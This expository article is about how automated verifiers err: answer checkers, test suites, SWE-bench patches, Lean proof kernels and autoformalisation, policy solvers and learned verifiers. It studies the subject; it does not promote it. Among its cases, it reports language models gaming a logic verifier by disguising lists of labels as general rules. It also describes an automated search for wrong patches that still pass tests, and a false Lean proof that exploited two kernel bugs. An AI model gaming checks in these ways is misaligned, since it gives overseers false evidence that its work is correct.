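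This 38.5% is the chance that a rejected answer is correct, which is different from the chance that the checker rejects a correct answer. The 87,000 are only about 9% of the roughly one million responses. The most common cause of these wrong rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the key, followed by formatting and then notation, such as an interval in one and an inequality in the other.

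Small details of a checker can change its error rate considerably. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers without changing their mathematical meaning, for example by adding a full stop. This is metamorphic testing applied to the checker instead of the model. Every rewritten answer is still correct, so every rejection is an error and nobody has to judge individual cases.

Four checker configurations accepted 95.2%, 87.3%, 79.9% and 53.8% of rewritten correct answers, counting only the kinds of rewrite each was designed to handle. The last two are settings of the same library, Math-Verify, and they gave different verdicts on 49.9% of the rewrites. Both accept one half written as a LaTeX fraction but reject the same fraction with a full stop after it. Whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures in the library's default setting. The configuration that accepted 87.3% never rejected a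 correct answer, but crashed or otherwise failed to return a verdict on the remaining 12.7%.

These percentages do not show how many correct answers a benchmark loses, because real responses contain the rewrites in different proportions. In its default setting, Math-Verify accepted 79.9% of the rewrites, but Huang and colleagues measured the library's average recall as 0.93 on real mathematics responses.

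A more lenient comparison can accept wrong answers. One checker in Xin's audit treats two numbers as equal if they differ by at most 0.01%. That tolerance is about 0.1 for a key of 1,081, so 1,082 fails, but it is 1 for a key of 10,000, so 10,001 passes. When Xin tested answers that were off by one, the checker rejected all of them for keys below 10,000 and accepted all of them for larger keys. This threshold isn't visible in the overall false positive rate of 16.0%.

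### Errors in the answer key

A wrong answer key makes the checker reject the true answer and accept the false one in the key. In Brown and colleagues' sample of 128 GSM8K problems, one had a wrong key, and it was the only problem that Llama-3-70B-Instruct never "solved" in 10,000 attempts. A smaller Llama model sometimes gave the wrong answer in the key and received credit for it.

Error rates in reference answers vary widely between datasets. Gupta and Joshi cite faults in 11% of HumanEval's reference solutions and about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, which marks individual steps of mathematical reasoning as right or wrong. Annotation errors appeared in 62% of a sample of tasks that involve turning questions into database queries.

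A mismatch with the key may also reflect a legitimate difference in interpretation. *Theoria* (2026) describes a system that certifies solutions to questions from a vetted part of Humanity's Last Exam. Of the 105 answers it certified, 96 matched the key. The other nine differed in convention, extraction or interpretation, and all nine were judged defensible in the evaluation. The system's precision is therefore 91.4% by the key and 100% if defensible mismatches count as correct. The second standard can only raise the figure, because it adds credit for defensible mismatches and removes none for matches.

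### Why test suites err the other way

A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. A wrong program can pass because the suite covers only some possible inputs. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in 1970 that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none.

A program that adds two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, or about 18 billion billion. At a billion tests per second, trying them all would take almost 600 years. Exhaustive testing is practical only for very small input sets. A function whose output depends only on a single byte has 256 possible inputs, and passing a correct test for each one proves that the function is right.

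Passing random tests puts an upper bound on how often a program is likely to fail. If a program fails on a share ε of inputs, it passes n independent random tests with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. A program that fails on one input in a thousand has a 37% chance of passing 1,000 tests, and about 3,000 tests reduce that chance to 5%. The calculation doesn't apply to most benchmarks, because their test inputs are chosen by hand rather than at random.

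*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) gave an early measure of how often test suites pass incorrect code. It introduced HumanEval+, which extends the HumanEval benchmark with test inputs written by a language model and others made by altering existing inputs. According to Gupta and Joshi, the enlarged suite has 80 times as many tests and lowered models' measured success rates by up to 28.9%.

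Extended tests can be wrong too. Gupta and Joshi also cite a study of programs that passed the original MBPP tests but failed the extended ones. On inspection, only about half of these programs were wrong. False positive rates measured against the extended MBPP tests, as in Stroebl and colleagues' work, may therefore be too high.

### Patches that pass but are wrong

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 issues that developers have already fixed in open-source Python projects. The benchmark uses the developers' tests to judge the patches (code changes) that an AI agent proposes. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) examined passing patches from three agents.

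One issue concerned SymPy, a Python library for algebra. When a user switched off automatic evaluation, SymPy wrongly rejected the point (1, 2) for having imaginary coordinates. An agent's patch fixed this by skipping the check for imaginary coordinates whenever automatic evaluation was off. The patch passed the benchmark's tests, even though it also made SymPy accept points that did have imaginary coordinates, which it should reject.

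The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed as part of their fix. When Wang and colleagues ran all of each project's tests, 7.8% of the patches that had passed the benchmark failed. The researchers then had a language model write tests to compare each agent's patch with the developers' patch. On these tests, 29.6% of passing patches behaved differently from the developers' patch, though a difference is not always an error. The researchers inspected 77 of the differing patches and found that 28.6% were certainly wrong. They estimate that 11.0% of all passing patches are incorrect, and that counting these as successes raises the agents' reported success rates by about six percentage points.

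Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, found a higher rate using newer agents and stronger tests. They first added tests for code near each patch that the original suite never ran. They then had a language model write plausible but wrong patches that passed the existing tests, and generated further tests to catch them. The strengthened suites rejected 2,184 (19.78%) of 11,041 patches from 30 leading agents that had previously passed. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, moving it from first place to fifth.

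Some of these rejections are debatable. One issue asked developers of the web framework Django to pass a database password to another program through an environment variable, whose value must be a string. The original test used a string password. The new test also used other types, and it rejected 25 patches that didn't convert the password to a string. The developers' own patch converts it, but the request, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, doesn't mention non-string passwords.

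A deliberate search makes weak tests easier to find. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which an automated attacker looked for patches that were known to be wrong but passed the tests, and found them for 28.5% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks it tried. This figure doesn't measure how often ordinary agents submit wrong patches that pass.

### Tests that reject correct code

Tests can also require things that the task does not. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Software engineers found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required a particular implementation. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned, so correct solutions without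 a function of that name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description left out. For example, one task described a single bug, but its tests came from a fix for three bugs.

The flawed problems make up about 16% of the whole benchmark. The true share could be higher, since OpenAI did not audit the problems that o3 solved reliably.

Some models passed these tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description did not specify, and the model's reasoning included the approximate version of Django that had introduced it. The pass was therefore partly evidence that the model had memorized some of Django's history.

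OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Some have tests that are too strict, and others have tests so incomplete that partial fixes pass. The best pass rate had reached 80.3%. If that estimate is right, the model with that score passed broken tasks that make up at least about a tenth of the benchmark.

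Test suites for competitive programming have similar flaws. Brown and colleagues ran the CodeContests tests on solutions that the dataset lists as correct, and found failures in 35 of 122 problems. Some problems allow several outputs, but their tests accept only one. Other tests use inputs that break the problem's rules, such as a zero where the description specifies a positive number.

The same program can pass a test suite on one run and fail it on the next. Brown and colleagues found inconsistent test results for 11.3% of problems in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench. In two of these problems, the code handles Python sets, which have no fixed order, so a patch that doesn't sort the items passes only when they happen to come out in the right order.

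### What a fixed filter establishes

If a fixed filter tests for a property that is necessary for correctness, it may accept wrong outputs but will never reject correct ones. If the property is sufficient for correctness, the filter may reject correct outputs but will never accept wrong ones. If the property is neither necessary nor sufficient, the filter can make both kinds of error.

Whether passing a check is necessary or sufficient for correctness can change with the definition of "correct" or with a single test. If "correct" also requires sound reasoning, matching a correct answer key is no longer sufficient, and the same program accepts some outputs that reach the right answer through unsound reasoning. Passing a test suite is no longer necessary if one test requires a function name missing from the task description, and the suite then rejects some correct programs as well as accepting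 some incorrect ones. Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude that the direction of a verifier's errors depends on what it tests and who built it, not on whether it is a rule or a model.

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) examines a logic checker that applies its rule perfectly but still accepts wrong outputs. A model reads descriptions of trains labelled eastbound or westbound and has to state a general rule that explains the labels. For example, if train 0 has a red car and goes east, while train 1 has a blue car and goes west, a good answer is that a train goes east if it has a red car.

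The checker applies the answer to the listed trains and checks whether the resulting labels are right. It does not compare the answer with a reference rule, because the same rule can take many forms. "Train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west" therefore passes, although it is only a list of labels. Some models produced lists disguised as rules, such as a rule that a train goes east if it has one of several cars identified by name.

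Helff and colleagues detected both shortcuts by renaming the trains and cars while keeping their colours and other attributes. A general rule still gives the right labels after this change, but a list of names does not. On 250 hard tasks, GPT-5 Nano took a shortcut 184 times and gave a rule that survived renaming on only 3% of tasks. The larger GPT-5 took one shortcut and solved 50%. If only the labels had been checked, GPT-5 Nano would have scored about 77% and beaten GPT-5. The shortcuts appeared only in models that were trained, or that the researchers presumed were trained, with rewards from automatic checks.

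Renaming makes the check stricter, but a pass still shows only that the rule fits the listed trains without relying on their names. In the two-train example, "a train goes east if it has no blue car" also passes. The two rules give different answers for a train whose only car is green.

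## Proof checkers and the gap between a claim and its formal statement

A test suite runs a program only on chosen inputs, but a proof can cover every input, and software can check the proof. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a *formal proof* as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Programs that do this are called *proof assistants*. The most popular among mathematicians is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013.

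Until recently, people had to translate proofs by hand into a form a proof checker could read. According to Hales, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean, which AI had generated in 11 days.

If a correctly working proof checker accepts a proof, the formal statement is true, given the system's axioms. But people usually care about a claim in ordinary language, and the proof supports that claim only if the formal statement is a *faithful formalisation*, meaning that it keeps the claim's meaning.

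### How Lean checks a proof

Every expression in Lean has a type. The number 6, for example, has the type ℕ, the natural numbers. A mathematical statement is a type, and a proof of it, called a *proof term*, is an expression of that type. To check a proof, Lean works out the type of the proof term and compares it with the statement.

Suppose h is a proof that for every n, if n is even, then n² is even, and e is a proof that 6 is even. Applying h to 6 gives a proof that if 6 is even, then 6² is even. Applying the result to e gives a proof that 6² is even, so the whole proof term is `h 6 e`. At each application, Lean checks that the argument has the required type. If e proved that 4 is even, the types would not match and Lean would reject the term.

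A small program called the *kernel* does this checking. Real proof terms are too long to write by hand, so people and AI systems write shorter commands that other parts of Lean expand into terms. Mistakes in those parts don't endanger the result, because the kernel checks whatever they produce. In their lecture notes *Lean*, Freer and Subramanian (2026) argue that a small trusted kernel checking untrusted proof terms is a natural fit for AI-assisted mathematics. The proof term serves as a certificate regardless of who or what wrote it.

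The kernel also accepts axioms, which are statements without proofs. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three:

- `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other.
- `Quot.sound` makes related objects equal once a mathematician has grouped them together, as when 1 and 8 count as the same number because they differ by 7.
- `Classical.choice` picks an element from any type that has at least one.

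Authors can add their own axioms, including the theorem they want to prove. They can also write `sorry`, a placeholder that makes Lean accept an unfinished proof with a warning. Readers can use Lean to list the axioms behind a theorem, which exposes both.

Trust in the three axioms and Lean's rules rests on a comparison with set theory. Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, cite earlier work showing that Lean's logic is free of contradiction exactly when a certain set theory is. That theory is ZFC, the usual axioms of mathematics, plus the assumption that there are infinitely many inaccessible cardinals, a kind of very large infinite number. They also prove a closer connection, that the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers can be proved in both systems.

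### Three versions of one theorem

By the extreme value theorem, a continuous function on a closed interval reaches a largest value somewhere in the interval. The table gives three attempts to state the theorem formally. In each, f is a real-valued function on the interval [a, b], with a ≤ b.

| Version | Formal statement | Provable? |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | If f is continuous, there is a c in [a, b] such that, for every x in [a, b], f(x) ≤ f(c) | Yes |
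| Missing hypothesis | There is a c in [a, b] such that, for every x in [a, b], f(x) ≤ f(c) | No |
| Reversed quantifiers | If f is continuous, then for every x in [a, b] there is a c in [a, b] such that f(x) ≤ f(c) | Yes |

A proof of the faithful version establishes the theorem, because one point c has to work for every x.

Without continuity, the statement is false. On the interval from 0 to 1, let f(x) = x when x is below 1, and let f(1) = 0. The function's values get arbitrarily close to 1 but never reach it, so it has no largest value. No generator can prove this version, however good it is at mathematics. It could prove the negation, but that would refute only the faulty translation, not the extreme value theorem.

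Reversing the quantifiers allows c to depend on x. Choosing c = x turns the inequality into f(x) ≤ f(x), which is always true. The proof takes one line and never uses continuity, so it also works for the function with no largest value. Lean would accept this proof, even though the proof shows nothing about largest values.

A formal translation that is weaker than the original claim can pass the checker easily, so someone has to read the statement to find the problem, whereas people may notice a translation that is too strong because nobody can prove it.

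Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians, gives a realistic example of a formal statement that is stronger than the intended claim. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. The post's two-line Lean version lets a, b and c be any natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, this version is false. Lean still compiles it, because a false statement can be well-formed, but would reject any attempted proof.

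Definitions can also change a claim's meaning. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) describes a text that defines a number as the least n for which x + y = n has no solution in natural numbers. There is no such n, since x = n and y = 0 is always a solution. But the Lean function for the least element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. If the text then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and claims that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1, a Lean translation using this function sets n = 0 and r = 1, and the proof compiles even though the original claim was about a number that doesn't exist.

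### Four questions about "checked in Lean"

The Xena Project's post proposes four questions for anyone who reads that a result has been checked in Lean, especially if AI wrote the code:

1. Does the Lean statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

The post's main example is OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers in October 2026. The release included Lean code for 290 theorems, but for about 38 of them (13%) the code does not state the paper's main result. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is instead the paper's Corollary 5.4, which the post calls an impressive achievement in itself. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered every main result, so a reader who took the presence of checked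 code as evidence for a paper's main result would be mistaken.

OpenAI withdrew three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. This is weak evidence that checked papers are safer. If each of the 290 theorems belonged to a different paper, about 60% of the papers would have no code, so three papers picked at random would all lack it about a fifth of the time. The three withdrawals also share an error, which makes them closer to one event than to three independent ones.

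#### Reading the statement

An expert can quickly spot the error in the two-line version of Fermat's theorem, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. A Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needed more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib, Lean's main library, whose contents human experts check carefully.

The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The file that states the theorem imports over 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, about 5,600 of which contain the relevant definitions. In a post about the proof, one commentator reported not having met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups in the list, and considered the existence of the proof the strongest evidence that the formal statement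 is right.

That evidence rules out some mistakes better than others. If a definition described the wrong group, the correct group would probably be missing from the list, and the statement would then be false and impossible to prove. If a definition were loose enough to admit extra groups, the theorem would become weaker and easier to prove, as happened when the quantifiers were reversed.

#### Running the code and fixing the target

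Compiling the code can require a powerful computer. Anthropic asked the post's author to examine its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but the author's own computer ran out of memory. Anthropic then provided a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled on it.

To answer the third question, a reader can use Comparator, a program that checks a Lean proof against a statement fixed in advance. It takes a challenge file containing the statement, a separate solution file containing the proof, and a list of permitted axioms, so whoever writes the solution cannot weaken the theorem or assume it. The settings shown on Reservoir, Lean's package site, permit only the three standard axioms. De Moura's *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI* gives an example in which the challenge leaves a number, `large`, undefined and asks for a proof that 37 < `large`. The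 solution sets `large` to 38 and proves the inequality.

Comparator checks that a proof establishes the statement in the challenge file, whether or not that statement is the intended one. If the file contains the extreme value theorem with its quantifiers reversed, a one-line proof of the reversed statement will pass.

### A false proof that passed two checkers

According to the Collatz conjecture, any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" that Lean's kernel accepted without `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. The proof was invalid, and *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains how it passed.

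The bug concerned inductive types, which a user defines by listing the ways to build their members. A natural number, for instance, is either zero or the successor of another natural number. When one such type was nested inside another, the kernel sometimes dropped an argument without checking its type. Someone could put an invalid argument there and prove `False`, a statement that should have no proof. Any statement follows from `False`, so they could then prove anything.

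Kiran Gopinathan reduced the exploit to a short proof of `False` and reported it on July 28. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour later. De Moura stresses that the mistake was in the software and not in Lean's logic, so the comparison with set theory still holds. But the mistake does mean the kernel had not implemented that logic perfectly.

Lean users can export a proof and check it again with an independent kernel. Kumar's proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, the main independent kernel, which is written in a different programming language from Lean's. The two kernels had unrelated bugs, and the proof exploited both. Nanoda checked the argument that Lean's kernel missed but failed to verify a name elsewhere in the term. Nanoda's developers had already fixed this bug, so the current version would have rejected the proof.

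Lawrence Paulson, who developed the proof assistant Isabelle, doubts the value of independent checking. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he writes that he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. Storing complete proof terms for such checkers also takes a lot of memory. He compares this to towing a spare car that turns out not to work when the first one breaks down.

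De Moura's postmortem, published two days later, reports evidence in favour of checking proofs with an independent kernel. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to search Lean's kernel for more mistakes. It found several, and nanoda caught all of them. De Moura concludes that independent checking still works as long as users keep both programs up to date, since the Collatz exploit needed two separate bugs.

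The value of a second checker depends on how it was built, as with panels of judges. Lean4lean, another independent kernel, had the same bug as the official one because its developers had copied that part of the design. An attacker can also search for a proof that exploits a bug in each checker, which makes joint failures more likely than you would expect from the two error rates.

#### Kernels with proofs of their own

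The developers responded by verifying a checker. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a kernel that Claude wrote in Lean and proved consistent under heavy supervision by Joachim Breitner. The theorem is that any collection of definitions and proofs con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so con-leche can never accept a proof of `False`. This result depends on the set theory being consistent and on the official kernel, which checked the proof.

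Even a verified kernel depends on a compiler that might contain bugs. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, and to prove that the translation follows the same algorithm. A false proof would now probably be accepted only if two unrelated compilers had matching bugs. Checking all of Mathlib with con-leche takes about 100 seconds on eight processor threads.

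When Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, people used con-leche to check it. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports never having seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless explicitly asked to. The kernel is now probably the best-defended part of the process, but its defences don't test whether a formal statement means what its author intended.

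### The Navier–Stokes dispute

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that, with a suitable external force, a solution that starts out smooth can break down in finite time. It published a paper and a Lean proof. Bastounis and colleagues compared the two and found that the Lean proof does not follow the paper's argument.

*Autoformalisation*, the translation of mathematics into formal language by AI, can refer to two tasks. In one, the formal theorem is fixed and the AI may use the written proof as a guide, but any proof that Lean accepts counts as a success. In the other, the AI has to translate every definition, lemma and step faithfully, so only this task tests the written proof.

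Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a flawed proof that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is non-negative whenever x ≥ −1. The proof factorised p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because it equals −1 at x = 0, while p(0) = 1. When they asked the model to write this argument in Lean, it used the correct factorisation, (x + 1)(x − 1)², and produced a valid proof. Lean had therefore checked a proof of the theorem, which is true, but the argument they had supplied was still wrong.

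#### Two mismatches

One difference in the Navier–Stokes work concerns Lemma 8.6 of the paper. Let ‖G‖ᵣ be the largest absolute value that a function G or any of its derivatives up to order r takes. The lemma concerns an operation N, which takes the derivative of a function in a fixed direction, and bounds the effect of undoing it. For a constant that may depend on m, the two versions are:

- Written paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ constant × ‖F‖ₘ₊₄
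- Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ constant × ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

The Lean bound is weaker because it requires a bound on one more derivative of F. Both proofs break F into waves of frequency k and add up their contributions. Undoing N multiplies a wave by at most a constant times 1 + |k|, and taking m derivatives multiplies it by up to about |k|ᵐ. If the first m + 4 derivatives of F are bounded, the wave at frequency k has size at most a constant times (1 + |k|)^−(m+4). Multiplying these factors leaves at most a constant times (1 + |k|)⁻³. In two dimensions the number of frequencies of size about r is proportional to r, so the total behaves like the sum of r × r⁻³ = r⁻², which is finite.

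The Lean proof uses one more derivative and gets (1 + |k|)⁻⁴, whose sum is also finite. By this calculation the written bound is correct too, so the mismatch does not indicate a mistake. But Lean did not check the stronger bound, which the formal proof does not use.

The other mismatch is more serious and concerns a bound used to show that two solutions are identical. The paper bounds a term involving pressure by a quantity B, which measures the size of the difference between the solutions' velocities in a region. The Lean bound also involves A, which measures how quickly that difference varies from place to place. The formal proof uses different inequalities, and neither bound can simply replace the other. Lean's acceptance of the formal proof therefore does not directly support the paper's inequality.

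#### What remains in doubt

Bastounis and colleagues write that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct. They argue that readers should still review the written proof as they would any other, but they do not claim that it is wrong. How far this counts against OpenAI depends on what it promised. Its code repository describes the contents as formalisations of "the results presented in" the paper, which is fair if "results" means the main theorems, but not if it includes every lemma.

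OpenAI does not appear to have answered the criticism. Villatoro (2026), in *El problema del milenio de Navier–Stokes y la traducción de Lean*, takes the opposite view from Bastounis and colleagues. Villatoro argues that mathematicians have to validate the Lean code, not the written paper, and that nobody yet knows whether the proof is correct. The code has more than 423,500 lines, and Villatoro argues that a conceptual error in any one of them would invalidate the proof.

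People have to read the final statement of a formal proof and the definitions it depends on, since an error there could leave a valid proof of the wrong theorem. They don't have to read the lines in the middle, because the proof checker's kernel would reject an invalid step, and a strange but valid lemma does no harm. For the classification of finite simple groups, the definitions needed for the final statement made up about 2% of the imported code.

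### How often translations are unfaithful

The 13% figure for OpenAI's release counts only code that omits the main theorem, so it misses code that tries to state the theorem but gets it wrong. Benchmarks offer a more direct measure of such errors. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025), Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh audited miniF2F, a widely used set of competition problems with formal statements. They found discrepancies between the formal and informal versions of more than half the problems. Some formal versions were simpler than the originals, so a system could earn credit without solving the intended problem.

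They also tested whether AI systems could start from the informal problem, translate it and then prove it. Published success rates were 97% for translation and 69% for proof, which would give about 67% if the two steps failed independently, but the best combination solved about 36%. After they corrected the benchmark, the best result was 70%, so a large part of the apparent failure had come from the reference statements.

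Whole textbooks are harder to translate accurately. In the spring of 2026, Meta announced that AI had translated material from 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. Hales lists the project among the year's milestones, but Bastounis and colleagues quote several Lean users who examined the code and disagreed. For one book, Meta's paper reported a success rate of 56%, but Jack McCarthy could not find one accurate statement among those counted as successes. In the algebraic geometry material, Brian Nugent found that the successful parts were exactly those already in Mathlib. Meta had checked the translations for faithfulness mostly with other AI systems, which are prone to similar misreadings.

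These critics examined the parts they knew, so their figures do not give a rate for all 26 books. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved*, a smaller audit with a similar pattern, applies the Xena Project's four questions to the 26 Lean files behind a website written by an AI model. Six kernels accepted every file, but thirteen statements on the site claimed more than the files proved. Instances of the model that wrote the site did the reading, so they may have missed other overstatements.

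Naskrecki's *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* separates translating statements from translating proofs, which helps explain why the faithfulness of statements lags behind the correctness of proofs. When a proof fails, the AI gets an error message and can try again until the kernel accepts the proof, but a wrong statement usually produces no error message.

### Checking answers against a company policy

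Some products apply the same approach to ordinary text. They translate a company's policy and a chatbot's answer into logic, then check whether the answer follows from the policy. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells one such product.

Suppose a shop's policy is that customers can return an item if and only if it is unopened and arrived no more than 30 days ago. Let U mean that the item is unopened, d the number of days since delivery, and R that the customer can return it. The policy becomes

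R if and only if (U and d ≤ 30)

A customer asks about returning a lamp, and the chatbot replies, "It arrived 20 days ago, so you can return it." This becomes the formal claim "if d = 20, then R", where d is the number of days since delivery and R means that the customer can return the lamp. A solver then searches for a case that obeys the return policy but makes the claim false. It finds one in which d = 20 and the lamp has been opened, so the check rejects the answer. If the chatbot adds "as long as you haven't opened it", no such case exists and the answer passes.

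The solver's step is as dependable as a proof checker's, but it works only on the translations. If the translator leaves out the word "unopened", the policy becomes R if and only if d ≤ 30, and the chatbot's first reply passes because it follows validly from a wrong premise. The translator could also confuse the delivery date with the purchase date. Even with a perfect translation, the solver cannot detect that the shop changed its policy last week or that the customer is mistaken about the date.

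Bayless and colleagues at AWS describe a system of this kind in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (2025). A language model translates the policy in advance, and people can inspect and correct the result. This is practical because policies rarely change, but each answer must be translated while the customer waits. When accuracy matters most, the system translates the answer several times and checks whether the versions are logically equivalent. Like other consistency tests, this misses a misreading that the model makes every time.

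The team reports soundness above 99% on its benchmarks, which it describes as a near-zero rate of false positives. This rate was measured on the whole system, including its translations, and is not a guarantee. Suppose the false positive rate is 1% and the system accepts half of all correct answers. By Bayes' rule, 99.8% of accepted answers are correct if 90% of the chatbot's answers are correct, but only about 93% are if 20% of its answers are correct. An unusual policy, or customer phrasing that differs from the benchmark's, could change both error rates.

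### Proof as a social process

Computer scientists were arguing about the value of formal proofs long before AI could write them. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading the proof, explaining it to colleagues, simplifying it and using the theorem in other work, rather than by checking every logical step. This process tends to expose errors. A formal proof that a program is correct is usually too long and tedious for anyone to read or discuss, so it doesn't go through this process.

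They also pointed out that people's requirements for a program are informal, while a specification is formal. Somebody has to translate the requirements into the specification by informal judgement, and no formal proof can cover that step.

Their objection to length is now somewhat weaker, because the kernel checks every step of a proof and nobody has to read 13 million lines to trust that each step is valid. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, in which no researcher can personally verify every result they rely on. With a proof assistant, mathematicians can build on work by people they have never met, or by an AI system, without repeating the checks. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, describes using AI to verify research papers in Lean. A paper's author is well placed to judge whether a formal statement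 matches the intended claim.

The point about translation has held up better. People found the problems with Meta's textbooks by reading the code and comparing notes in public, the kind of social process DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis described. Mathlib's definitions are trustworthy largely because experts review them and many others use them. A wrong definition in a widely used library tends to cause trouble for somebody, who then reports it, but definitions that an AI writes for a single proof aren't widely used.

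In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort to formalise mathematics but warn that rushing to formalise everything could do lasting damage. Bastounis and colleagues add that rushing could let an error in a basic definition into a shared library. Later theorems may then depend on that definition, and each will have a valid proof of a statement its author did not intend.

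Mathematicians also want to understand why a theorem is true. Bastounis and colleagues quote a September 2026 declaration, initiated by 25 Fields Medal winners, that calls solving problems a proxy for "conceptual understanding and insight". A Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis would settle whether the hypothesis is true, but much of the interest in a proof lies in methods that might work on other problems. To learn those methods, readers need an argument they can follow, and if the written argument differs from the formal proof, they still have to check the written one themselves.

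## How learned verifiers differ from fixed filters

A learned verifier can judge the many outputs that have no answer key, test suite or formal statement to check them against, such as a medical explanation. It can also recognise that 45° and π/4 are the same angle even though nobody programmed that in. Its reliability depends on how developers trained it and which outputs it checks.

### Types and training

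The simplest type scores a finished solution. To train one, developers have a generator write many solutions to problems with known answers. They label a solution c = 1 if its final answer matches the key and c = 0 if it doesn't, then train a model to predict the label with a score s between 0 and 1. The usual penalty for each solution is

−[c ln s + (1 − c) ln(1 − s)]

The penalty for scoring a correct solution at 0.9 is 0.11, compared with 2.30 for scoring it at 0.1. If the model cannot distinguish between certain solutions, it minimises the penalty by giving each of them a score equal to the share that are correct. A well-trained model's score therefore estimates the chance that a solution is correct.

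The verifier's estimate depends on how often the training solutions were correct. Suppose half of them were, and a score of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1 that a solution is correct. If a new generator is right only 10% of the time, its prior odds are 1 to 9. By Bayes' rule, the same evidence gives odds of 4 to 9, or a 31% chance that the solution is correct. This correction still assumes that the new generator's mistakes look like the old one's.

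*Process verifiers* score a solution after each step. People can label the steps by hand, but this is slow. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) describes a popular alternative in which developers stop a solution partway, let the generator finish it, and record the result r, which is 1 if the completed solution is correct and 0 otherwise. They then train the verifier to minimise the average of (V − r)², where V is its score for the unfinished solution. If seven in ten completions of an unfinished solution succeed, the best score for it is 0.7.

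Such a score predicts success, not whether the latest step is right. A wrong step that the generator usually corrects can score higher than a correct step that leads into a difficult calculation.

Small errors also add up over many steps. Suppose a process verifier rejects any solution in which it flags a step, and it wrongly flags each correct step 2% of the time, independently of the others. A correct solution with 10 steps passes 82% of the time, but one with 50 steps passes only 36% of the time.

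Process verifiers can also guide a generator as it writes, and their errors accumulate there too. In an example from Rohatgi and colleagues, a generator writes strings of the letters a, b and c, and a string is valid if it contains no c. The letters a and b are equally good, but the verifier overrates strings that end in a. If it overrates them by 10%, the generator picks a 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. This hardly matters in a string of 10 letters, but a string of 10,000 will contain about 5,240 a's, a number that unbiased sampling would almost never produce. The strings are all valid, but they are not a fair sample of the valid ones. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of verifier errors, a generator can avoid this build-up by sometimes erasing what it has written and trying again.

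Generative verifiers write a critique and then a verdict such as "Correct" or "Incorrect". *Generative Verifiers* (2024), from researchers at Google, treats verification as text prediction, the task language models already perform. The probability the model gives to "Correct" can serve as a score.

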